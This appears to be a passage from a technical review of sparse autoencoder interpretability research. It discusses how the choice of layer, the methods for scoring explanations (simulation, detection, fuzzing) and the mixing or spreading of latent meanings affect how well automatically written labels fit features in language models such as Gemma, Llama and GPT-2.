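Some newer designs cover several layers with a single dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders to address cross-layer superposition. Anthropic's *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) proposes a way to find features that are consistent across layers and across models. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) applies a shared dictionary to the residual stream.

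### Later layers and complete suites

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI chose later layers. They used layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small and a layer five-sixths of the way through models of the GPT-4 series, because they wanted a layer that contained many features but was not yet specialized for predicting the next token. In early trials, SAEs for the last layer of GPT-2 small looked worse than those for layer 8.

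Unlike the Claude 3 Sonnet team, they also compared layers, using dictionaries of 32,768 latents in GPT-2 small. No layer was best on every measure:

- Simple patterns of tokens explained latents best in early layers.
- Individual latents in later layers were better at recovering known properties of a text, and deleting one affected the scores of fewer output tokens.
- Reconstruction error, relative to the size of the activations, grew with depth until the last two layers, where it fell.
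- Replacing the activations with their reconstructions did more harm to the model's predictions the later the layer, even at the end.

Researchers would therefore choose an early layer to get latents with easily described triggers, and a later layer to get latents that track properties such as sentiment. The next section covers how labels written by language models vary with depth.

Complete suites avoid the selection effect by including an SAE for every layer. Llama Scope does this for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2, and Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models. However, they usually capture less detail in each layer. In the version of Llama Scope that Cho and colleagues analysed, each of the 32 layers has 32,768 latents, or about 1 million in total. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet covers only one layer but has 32 times as many latents as this whole suite. A narrow concept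 that has its own latent in the larger dictionary could share one with related concepts in a smaller dictionary, so the suites are better for comparing layers than for listing the concepts in any one layer.

### Choosing a layer for several languages

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) replaces the usual guess about depth with a calculation. The aim is to steer a model into writing in a chosen language. For each of 21 languages, the researchers average the activations on text in that language and subtract the average for the others, which gives one vector per language. They then calculate how strongly each pair of vectors is correlated. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of correlations, the layer's multilinguality is:

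f = λ₁ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The quantity f is the share of the variation that follows a single common pattern. The researchers define the separability of the languages as 1 − f and choose layers where the two are equal, at f = 1/2. If every pair of the 21 languages had the same positive correlation r, f would be (1 + 20r) / 21, which equals 1/2 at r = 0.475. The researchers say that 1/2 is a working definition of balance and not necessarily the best threshold.

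The calculation uses the residual stream, so researchers can choose a layer before training any SAEs. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave layer 15. In the SAEs for that model, the balance point lay between layers 13 and 15. For Gemma 2 9B, the calculation gave layers 14 and 23. These layers offered the best compromise between writing in the intended language and preserving text quality.

| Study | Model | Layer chosen | Approximate depth |
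|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Halfway | 50% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 series | Five-sixths of the way | 83% |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 to 15 of 32 | 41% to 47% |
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Gemma 2 9B | 14 and 23 of 42 | 33% and 55% |

All of these except layer 14 of Gemma fall between 38% and 92% depth, the range of the workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a broad band of layers is suitable, not just the exact middle. The best layer also depends on the task. When the prompt already asked for the language the researchers were steering towards, Llama's results kept improving with depth, while Gemma's were better at earlier layers.

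An SAE's training text matters as well as its layer. The researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same settings and about 123 million tokens per SAE. The multilingual set did better on every measure of translation and summarization in Gemma, but the gains were smaller in Llama. The Llama Scope SAEs had no balance point at any layer and were almost useless for steering between languages. Their latents separated the languages less well than the raw residual stream did, which the researchers attribute partly to mostly English training data.

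## How explanations are scored, and how the scores vary with depth

A label such as "sarcasm" is a guess about when a latent is active. To check the guess, researchers give the label to a language model, ask it to predict the latent's activity on other text, and compare its predictions with the recorded activations. In the three most common tests, the model predicts an activation for every token, judges whether the latent is active in a whole passage, or judges whether it is active on a few marked tokens. Latents from one model had a median score of 0.29 on the first test and about 0.75 on the other two, so what counts as a moderate score depends on the test.

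### Simulation scoring

OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in its 2023 work on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarize the procedure. GPT-4 first writes an explanation from the 20 pieces of text, out of 50,000, that activate a neuron most strongly. Scoring then takes three steps:

1. A simulator model, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and some text, but not the true activations.
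2. It predicts an activation for every token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

If aᵢ is the true activation at token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

A score of 1 means the predicted and actual activations rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict the activations. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator only has to get the relative strengths right.

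An explanation's score depends on the text used to test it. Most neurons and latents are inactive on most tokens, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the strongest-activating passages with random ones. These scores are higher, but the mixture does little to penalise labels that are too broad. EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' labelling method, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, but it could score almost as well as the correct one, because nearly every "stop" in the strongest passages will follow "don't" or "won't", and random passages will seldom contain the word at all. EleutherAI describes this scoring method as biased towards recall, meaning that it favours labels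 that cover all of a feature's activity, even if they also cover text where the feature is inactive.

OpenAI also used a stricter test, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones. Researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated values and measure how much the model's predictions change. They compare this with the change from replacing every activation with the neuron's average. If the simulated values change the predictions a quarter as much as the average does, the score is 0.75. This test takes a lot of compute, so OpenAI mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable proxy. It also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

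### A ten-token example

The sentence "Great, another meeting. Just what I needed." has ten tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one. In this example, a latent is labeled "sarcasm", and its true and simulated activations are each either 0 or 1.

In the first case, the latent is active only on "needed", and the simulator marks all five tokens of the second sentence. The averages are 0.1 and 0.5. The numerator is 0.5, the sum of 0.45 for "needed", −0.05 for each of the four tokens marked wrongly, and 0.05 for each of the five left unmarked. The denominator is √(0.9 × 2.5), or 1.5, so the correlation is 0.33.

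| Latent is active on | Simulator marks | Precision | Recall | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "needed" | The last five tokens | 0.2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| The last five tokens | "needed" | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| The final full stop | "needed" | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

Precision is the share of marked tokens on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of active tokens that the simulator marks. In one of the first two cases, the label led the simulator to mark far too many tokens, and in the other far too few. Both cases have a correlation of 0.33, so the score doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

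In the third case, the simulator correctly identified a sarcastic passage but missed the active token by one position. Its score is slightly below 0, the score expected for a label unrelated to the latent. This kind of mistake is easy to make with an abstract feature, because the idea of sarcasm doesn't determine whether a model should register it at the last word or at the punctuation that follows.

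Adding another 990 tokens on which the latent was inactive and the simulator predicted nothing would raise the first two correlations to 0.45 and bring the third almost exactly to 0. For rare on-off activity, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall (here √0.2, or 0.45), so the formula treats the two kinds of mistake equally. The bias that EleutherAI describes comes from the chosen text, which has few tokens where a broad label would wrongly predict activity.

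### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a classifier that separates text that activates a latent from text that doesn't. Because a latent is inactive almost everywhere, whether it is active at all accounts for most of the variation in its activity. They proposed several such tests, and other researchers have mainly adopted two of them.

In detection, a scorer model receives the label and five passages at a time, and predicts whether each passage activates the latent, without having to identify where. In all three cases of the ten-token example, a scorer that recognized the sarcasm would be right. Errors of position therefore don't lower a detection score, but a label that doesn't describe the right kind of context does.

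In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The latent is active on the marked tokens in some passages and inactive on them in others. A label that is vague about context can still score well if it describes the tokens well. A scorer might accept a mark on "needed" as sarcastic but reject one on the full stop, so the error in the third case would still lower the label's fuzzing score somewhat.

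The tests can give the same label very different scores, as two latents from Gemma 2 9B show. One is mostly active on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because", and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could recognize a marked "is" as a fitting verb. It scored 0.43 on detection because it is too vague to identify which of the many passages with such verbs activate the latent. The other latent responds to web addresses that contain a query. Its label scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. It is easy to tell a marked link from a marked non-link, but the simulator also had to predict which parts of each link would activate the latent.

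Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5. When they paired latents with random labels, the median score was 0.51 on both tests. The middle half of these scores ran from 0.45 to about 0.57, so a single latent that scores 0.57 may have a worthless label. The table compares the tests on latents from Gemma 2 9B, with labels by Llama 3.1 70B.

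| Test | What the scorer predicts | What it forgives | Median with random labels | Median with real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation at every token | Wrong overall scale | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Detection | Whether a passage activates the latent | Wrong position | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Fuzzing | Whether marked tokens fit | Vague context | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The real labels score about halfway between chance and perfect on detection and fuzzing, and less than a third of the way on simulation. Better labels would not raise these scores much. Human-written explanations for 100 of the latents had a median simulation score of 0.36, and they scored no higher than the language model's explanations on detection and fuzzing. A simulation score of 0.3 is therefore normal for a latent with a reasonable label.

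Across 800 explanations, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Fuzzing and simulation mainly test whether a label identifies which tokens activate the latent, while detection tests whether it identifies the contexts. Human ratings of how well labels described 81 latents agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B costs about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, the two newer tests, compared with $3,600 by the cheaper form of simulation.

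A high detection score can still overstate how good a label is, because half the passages in the test activate the latent, while most latents are active in fewer than one passage in a thousand. Suppose a label has a detection score of 0.8, with errors split evenly between active and inactive passages, and the latent is active in 100 out of 100,000 passages. The label would pick out 80 of the 100 active passages, along with 19,980 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so only 0.4% of the passages it picked out would activate the latent. Random inactive passages are also easy to reject because few of them resemble the active ones, so detection, like simulation on top-and-random text, would give the label "the word 'stop'" a good score.

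### Average scores by layer

In the published profiles, average scores fall with depth, stay level or peak in the middle of the network. If labels fit middle-layer latents unusually badly, average scores should dip there instead.

The earliest results are for neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht, simulation scores in GPT-2 XL were generally low and fell with depth. Neurons in layer 10, about a fifth of the way through the model's 48 layers, had an average top-and-random score of 0.147. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its 307,200 explanations scored poorly and that slightly over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. It also said that the method worked poorly on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

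The low scores are more informative about neurons than about what the layers represent. OpenAI also searched layer 10 for directions that a short explanation could predict, by repeatedly adjusting a direction to raise its score. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons found by the original method. The search favoured directions that are easy to explain, so its results aren't typical of the layer. But a layer whose neurons score about 0.15 can still contain directions that are much easier to explain.

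Cunningham and colleagues used the same test on SAE latents in small models from the Pythia family. The latents scored much higher than directions from other methods in early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 they did about as well as independent component analysis, an older statistical technique, and in the last layer they did little better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers. Alternatively, later features may be more complex because they build on earlier ones, or may be easier to describe by their effect on the output. The advantage could also shrink if the other methods score higher in later layers.

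Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, scored 100 latents per SAE in Pythia models of several sizes. They measured how often the scorer ranked a positive example above a negative one, so chance is again 0.5. Fuzzing and detection scores both declined with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, but there was no overall decline in the model with 1 billion. The dictionaries had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, so smaller models had smaller dictionaries. The decline may therefore be a property of small models or of small dictionaries. Heap and colleagues think that latents in larger dictionaries may be more specific, which would make the text that activates them easier to tell apart from other text.

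Paulo and colleagues found a different pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where fuzzing and detection scores were lowest in the first few layers and then stayed level through the rest of the network. The middle and late layers both had moderate scores. The study used about 300 latents per layer, from dictionaries of about 131,000 latents.

A newer test gives a different result for the first layer. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write prompts that should activate a latent if its label is right, and similar prompts that should not. Coverage (C) is the share of the first group that activates the latent, and rejection (R) is the share of the second group that doesn't. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2CR / (C + R), which is high only if both are high. An automated agent then revised the labels for up to ten rounds, using the results as feedback. The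 table shows averages for 250 latents in Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers.

| Layer (of 26) | Coverage, first label | Rejection, first label | Score, first label | Score, revised label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Scores are highest at layer 0 and similar across the other layers. The revised labels come closest to showing the expected dip, scoring 0.92 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 18, compared with 0.94 at layers 6 and 24. With only 50 latents per layer, differences this small could be due to chance.

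The first labels outside layer 0 were mainly too broad. Coverage was similar at layers 6 to 24, but latents activated on more of the prompts that should have left them inactive, especially at layers 18 and 24. Revising the labels fixed most of this problem. Liu and colleagues observed that layer 0 latents often respond to parts of words, capital letters or punctuation, while layer 18 has many "deep semantic features" whose explanations improved substantially over several rounds. At least some of the low scores in later layers are therefore due to poor first labels, not to latents being impossible to explain.

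The first-layer results may conflict because the tests treat weak activations differently. Paulo and colleagues sampled activating passages equally from each tenth of a latent's range of activation strengths, including the weakest. The entropy measurements described earlier showed that many latents in the first layers respond mainly to one token but also activate on unrelated ones. No short label would predict these stray activations. Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as activating only if the latent's activation exceeded a threshold, which could exclude many of the stray ones. The studies also used different models and dictionary sizes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

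### A benchmark that peaks in the middle

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) is the only one of these studies to report a peak in the middle. It compared SAEs at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma 2 2B and found the highest interpretability scores at layers 10 and 15. The benchmark doesn't use explanations, so this result may not contradict the premise that middle-layer features are only moderately interpretable.

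It instead uses 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. One story in each pair describes an extreme version of the subject and the other describes its opposite. For "computer", one story is about a vastly powerful machine, and the other is about a device that can't add two numbers. The researchers average each latent's activation over all the tokens of a story. If V₁ and V₂ are the resulting lists of averages for the two stories, and M is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all pairs, two quantities measure how strongly the latents distinguish the content:

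contrast = max |V₁ − V₂|

independence = max |V₁ + V₂ − M|

In both, "max" selects the latent with the largest normalized value. The final score adds the two quantities and subtracts 0.25 times a measure of how many latents are active. A high score means that at least one latent responds very differently to the two stories, and at least one responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject. It doesn't show that anyone could describe those latents, or that the thousands of others in the dictionary are interpretable.

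The subjects also limit what the peak can show about abstract features. Gulko and colleagues started from entries in Wikidata, an online database of facts, and used rules to filter out those that were obscure, ambiguous or too abstract. They wanted concepts familiar to an ordinary English speaker. An excellent latent for inner conflict would do little to raise an SAE's score on stories about computers.

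The researchers checked their score against SAEBench, a larger collection of tests for SAEs. In 77% of pairs, both methods rated the same SAE as more interpretable, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the score is useful for comparing SAE designs, but it doesn't validate the comparison of layers. The SAEs used to compare designs and dictionary sizes all came from layer 12, and those used to compare depths had no SAEBench scores.

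SAEBench's interpretability score is a form of detection. A language model writes a label for a latent and then uses it to predict which of a set of new passages activate the latent. The score is the share of predictions it gets right. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) calculated this score for 90 SAEs that differed in type and in number of active latents. The SAEs came from three models, but from only one layer near the middle of each, so the scores don't show how interpretability varies with depth. They also found that SAEs with higher scores were only slightly better for steering a model's output. Ranking the SAEs by interpretability and by steering gave the same order for about 65% of pairs.

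### Why the profiles have no common scale

| Study | What it scored | Model | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Neurons, by simulation | GPT-2 XL | Falls |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Latents, by simulation | Small Pythia models | Advantage over other methods shrinks |
| Heap and colleagues | Latents, by fuzzing and detection | Pythia, 70 to 410 million parameters | Falls |
| Heap and colleagues | Latents, by fuzzing and detection | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | No overall fall |
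| Paulo and colleagues | Latents, by fuzzing and detection | Gemma 2 9B | Low in the first few layers, then level |
| Liu and colleagues | Latents, by purpose-written prompts | Gemma 2 2B | Highest at layer 0, then roughly level |
| Gulko and colleagues | Whole SAEs, without labels | Gemma 2 2B | Peaks at layers 10 and 15 |

These scores were measured in different ways, so the rise from 0.147 for a neuron to 0.76 for a latent and 0.92 for a revised label should not be read as steady progress. The 0.147 is a correlation, for which an unrelated label gives about 0. The 0.76 is a share of correct answers, for which guessing gives 0.5. The 0.92 comes from prompts that a language model wrote to fit the label, which may be clearer examples than the passages in ordinary text.

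Rescaling the scores so that chance is always 0 wouldn't solve the problem, because the tests measure different abilities. The label for the web address latent would still score almost perfectly on fuzzing and poorly on simulation. If latents like this were more common at some depths than others, scores for the same SAEs would vary with depth differently on the two tests.

Scores also depend heavily on whether neurons or latents are being explained. When Paulo and colleagues scored the 32 most active neurons at each token in Llama 3.1 8B, the median fuzzing score was 0.55, barely above chance. Latents from the same model had a median of 0.81. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0.62 and 0.76. Scores in GPT-2 XL may therefore fall with depth because single neurons correspond less and less well to single features. If so, the fall is not evidence of how explainable the features are. Dictionary size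 has a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 9B, increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 to 131,000 latents raised the median detection score from 0.70 to 0.74.

Comparisons within a single study are the most informative, because the scorer, the text and the type of SAE stay the same from layer to layer. Of these, the results for Gemma 2 9B bear most directly on the premise, because they cover the full depth of a fairly large model and use standard tests of labels. They show no special difficulty in explaining the middle layers.

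### Why a layer's average says little about its abstract latents

Even a perfect depth profile would describe the average latent, which may be very different from the abstract ones. Suppose that 5 of the 100 latents sampled from a layer are abstract, and the other 95 have an average fuzzing score of 0.78. If the labels for the abstract latents were bad and averaged 0.60, the sample's average would be 0.771. If they were excellent and averaged 0.90, it would be only slightly higher, at 0.786.

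A difference of that size would be hard to detect. In Gemma 2 9B, the middle half of the fuzzing scores lay between 0.67 and 0.86, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14 if the scores follow a bell curve. An average over 100 latents would then typically be off by about 0.014 from sampling alone. Scores also vary widely within a single layer. The first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' layer 1 dictionaries had simulation scores from −0.11 to 0.57. Among their explanations, words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

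The average score can also change with depth because the mix of latents changes, even if no kind of latent becomes harder to label. If abstract latents scored 0.60 and others 0.80 at every depth, a layer with 5% abstract latents would average 0.79 and one with 30% would average 0.74. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that labels fit worse in the layer with the lower score. An average that stays flat across layers is just as ambiguous, since an increase in abstract latents could cancel out better labels for the rest.

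Some latents have no score. In the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, about 15% of latents in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and another 15% were active at most 200 times. A latent for a rare abstract idea could easily be among them.

Heap and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that averages can miss abstractness. They replaced a model's trained weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and scored the latents in the usual way. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, yet in many settings its average fuzzing scores were similar to those of the trained model, including for Pythia 6.9B, the largest model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, so that even a repeated word had no consistent representation.

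The random models score well because many of their latents respond to one particular word, and a label that names the word is easy to verify. To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if one token accounts for nearly all of the activation. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as expected if later latents depend less on particular words. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower and didn't rise this way. Two layers with similar average scores can therefore contain very different latents.

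None of these studies reports separate scores for latents that an independent test has identified as abstract. The nearest substitute is Heap and colleagues' plot of entropy and fuzzing score for individual latents in Pythia 6.9B. Entropy is higher for latents that are active on a wider variety of tokens. In the random models, latents with higher entropy generally had lower scores. The relationship was weaker in the trained model, where some latents had both high entropy and high scores.

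## Whether abstract features score moderately because they are diffuse

An abstract latent may score moderately because it is diffuse, so that no short label could fit it well. Researchers use "diffuse" loosely. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), a study of models that send each token to a few specialized sub-networks, applies the word to output features, whose activating texts are "often diffuse". For abstract features in the middle layers, it describes both the activating text and the effect on the output as inconclusive on their own. Both remarks come from its description of how it labels latents, so they are not measurements of diffuseness.

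"Diffuse" can mean at least four things, and each would lower a score in a different way.

| The latent is | Why its score would be lower | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Active over long stretches of text | The words that explain its activity may lie outside the passage | Longer passages raise the score |
| Active in a broad range of contexts | A short label covers too few of them, or too much else | Labels based on strong activations miss the weak ones |
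| Mixed in meaning | A label for one meaning misses the others | Separating the meanings raises the score |
| One of several that share a feature | The label describes the whole feature, but the latent covers only part | Related latents are active where this one is unexpectedly silent |

A latent can be diffuse in the text it covers but not in its meaning. For example, one that is active on every token of every legal contract has a single meaning and is easy to label.

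### Activity over long stretches of text

An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct each token's vector separately. *Beyond Token Scale* points out that this objective rewards capturing surface detail as well as meaning, so nothing specifically trains a latent to track the tone or topic of a whole paragraph.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how long a latent's signal remains in the residual stream after the latent activates. Let p be the component of the stream along the latent's direction. The persistence after τ tokens is:

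R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after activation − average p overall) / (average p at activation − average p overall)

If p averages 1 overall, 5 at activation and 3 ten tokens later, then R(10) = (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The signal lasted longer in ordinary documents than in text assembled from sentences of unrelated documents, so it depends partly on the wider context. Its duration varied greatly between latents.

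The researchers then trained SAEs in which each latent keeps a state h that carries over from one token to the next:

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

Here a(t) is the activation from token t alone, and training sets λ separately for each latent. Without new activation, the state halves at every token if λ is 0.5, but takes 69 tokens to halve if λ is 0.99. Most latents decayed quickly, and a small minority decayed slowly. The slowest held higher-level information. A simple classifier using them could identify a text's subject nearly as well as one using latents chosen using subject labels.

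Some high-level features are therefore diffuse, and the usual tests are poorly suited to them. With λ at 0.99, 72% of a latent's state would remain after 32 tokens, so a 32-token passage could easily begin after the words that activated it. Paulo and colleagues expected their 32-token passages to miss such features, but scores did not change significantly when they varied the passage length. Short passages are thus unlikely to explain moderate scores in general, though they could still lower the scores of the slow minority, which would barely affect the average.

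Activity can also be spread out without being continuous. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, observe that conceptual latents in ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions. This would lower simulation scores more than detection scores, for the same reason as the misplaced full stop in the ten-token example. The method in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead encourages high-level latents to activate similarly on neighbouring tokens.

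Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the average vector of a whole turn in a conversation. In one turn, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. In the turn-level SAE, latents for wrong answers to number puzzles were active, while an ordinary SAE had only latents for digits and numerical reasoning. The researchers picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. But it suggests that some diffuse properties have no latent in an ordinary SAE, and so get no score rather than a moderate one.

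### How labels fit weak activations

The best-known evidence that latents are broad comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 activations of each of four latents and asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the text matched the latent's label, from 0 (the label is irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly describes the text). The labels matched very well for strong activations and less well as activation fell. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is weakly active on similar bridges and other monuments.

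The researchers offer several explanations:

- **Confidence:** The model may use the strength of the activation to represent how likely it is that the concept is present.
- **Related ideas:** The latent may be most active on central examples of a concept and weakly active on its neighbours, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- **A flawed dictionary:** The SAE may fail to separate features that are distinct in the model.
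- **Interference:** Other features may register faintly because their directions overlap with this one.

They add that a label may be slightly wrong, with the error becoming obvious only at low activations. Of these explanations, only related ideas would make the latent broad. A flawed dictionary or interference would make it mixed, and confidence wouldn't make it diffuse. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can improve the match with little added reconstruction error, which suggests that some weak activations are noise.

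The weaker match isn't limited to abstract features. The researchers chose these four latents because they were easy to interpret, and one of them represents a single bridge.

One can check whether labels are to blame by removing them from the test. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) does this by showing a person or a language model five passages, four of which activate a latent about equally strongly, and asking which one doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People succeeded 65% of the time on average and 78% on the strongest activations. Language models were up to 20% less accurate on weak activations than on strong ones, but still did much better than chance. So weak activations are harder to recognize as a group even without a label, though they aren't random.

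In a second version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength. If strength measured only the degree of one property, a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to find as a weak one among strong ones. Llama 3.1 70B found the weakest example among the strongest 51% of the time, but found a strong one among weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the strong examples resemble one another and the weak ones don't, so one of the weak ones often looks like the odd one out. The result is evidence that confidence isn't the whole explanation, at least in the small model tested, which has 135 million parameters.

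### Labels based on strong activations or on all of them

Weak activations lower a score more when the test includes more of them. Suppose a label leads to the right answer for 95% of passages in the stronger half of a latent's activations, 60% in the weaker half and 80% of inactive passages. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, the label would score 0.79 if the active passages came from the whole range of activations, and 0.88 if they came only from the stronger half.

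The examples that the explainer model sees also affect its labels. Examples with the strongest activations can lead to labels that are too narrow, and examples from the whole range of activations can lead to labels that are too vague. Paulo and colleagues describe a case of each.

| Latent | Label based on | Gist of the label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | Strongest activations | Things that separate or protect | 0.80 | 0.74 |
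| "Buffer" | Whole range | Separation, and words such as "buff" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest activations | Food, meals and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions and articles | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the food latent, the varied examples hid a pattern that was clear in the strongest ones, and the resulting label was almost useless.

Across more than 500 latents, labels based on the strongest activations were better at ruling out inactive passages, but their accuracy fell more sharply on weak activations. These effects largely cancelled out, and sampling evenly from the whole range of activations raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77 and the median detection score from 0.72 to 0.74. The choice of examples can therefore determine whether a particular label succeeds, but it doesn't explain why typical scores are moderate.

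### Broad concepts with sharp boundaries

A concept can be broad without being vague. "Even number" applies to infinitely many things, but it is always clear whether a number is even. A latent with a boundary that clear could have a perfect score however many contexts it covered.

The code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet shows that an abstract latent can be broad and still have a fairly clear boundary. Templeton and colleagues found that it also activates when a program writes past the end of an array, asserts that 1 equals 2, adds text to a number or exits with an error code, but not on a misspelling in English prose. They didn't establish that it covers every kind of error, and suspect that the model has many other latents for errors. Its examples vary, but they can all be labelled "errors in code". The transit latent, which is weakly active even on instructions about screw holes, has a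 less clear boundary.

For a given accuracy, a label is even more useful for finding activating text when its latent is broad. In the previous section's example of a rarely active latent, only 0.4% of the passages that matched the label were active. If the latent were active in 5,000 of the 100,000 passages instead of 100, the same label would match 4,000 of them along with 19,000 inactive ones, so 17% of the matches would be active.

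Very frequent latents can also have definite functions. Sun and colleagues found some that track position in the text, others that respond to parts of speech, and others that promote words with a particular first letter. When they removed the directions of such latents from the activations and retrained the SAE, fewer very frequent latents formed, which is further evidence that these latents aren't just faults in the dictionary. A position-tracking latent might still score poorly, because its activating passages could be about anything. Its score would then be low because the excerpts don't reveal the pattern, not because the pattern is vague.

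### Latents with mixed meanings

If a latent responds to several unrelated things, a single description will miss some of them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore gives each unit several descriptions and measures how much they differ. For one unit in a late feed-forward layer of GPT-2 XL, the descriptions include quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. SAEs are meant to separate such mixtures but don't always succeed.

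Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tested whether less mixing leads to better scores. The main SAE is penalized when a second, much smaller SAE can easily rebuild its directions from a few common components. This encourages directions that don't blend others. In layer 20 of GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the penalty raised the average fuzzing score by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. These scores run from −1 to 1, so this is a rise from about 61.5% to 62.4% correct answers. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in an ordinary SAE. Mixing does seem to lower scores, but removing some of it helped very little.

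In the ordinary SAE, one latent responded to "too" meaning both "excessively" and "also", and scored 0.727. The new method split it into two latents, which scored 0.681 and 0.174. A mixture of meanings is easy to label if they share a word, because the label can name the word. The separate meanings are harder to label because the label must also describe the right contexts.

This kind of mixture is common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18% to 32% of the active latents in each layer of GPT-2 don't distinguish between the senses of an ambiguous word. The share was nearly the same in a dictionary four times as large. One latent in layer 8 was about equally active on different senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Latents like these are concrete, since they depend on a word's form rather than its meaning. If they are easy to label despite mixing senses,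 mixing could raise the scores of concrete latents relative to abstract ones.

Transcoders can be used to test how much interpretability scores depend on the type of dictionary. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared transcoders with SAEs trained on the outputs of the same feed-forward blocks. In Pythia 160M, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity, the transcoder's average fuzzing score was 85.4%, compared with 74.6% for the SAE, and its simulation score was 0.46, compared with 0.28. The transcoder's labels also stayed accurate at lower activation strengths than the SAE's did. The researchers infer that transcoder latents are more likely to keep a single meaning across the range of activation strengths.

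Some of the poor fit at weak activations therefore seems to come from the choice of dictionary, not from the model. The comparison isn't exact, because a transcoder takes the input to a computation and an SAE takes the result. The transcoder may have learned different features that are easier to describe, instead of separating the same features more cleanly.

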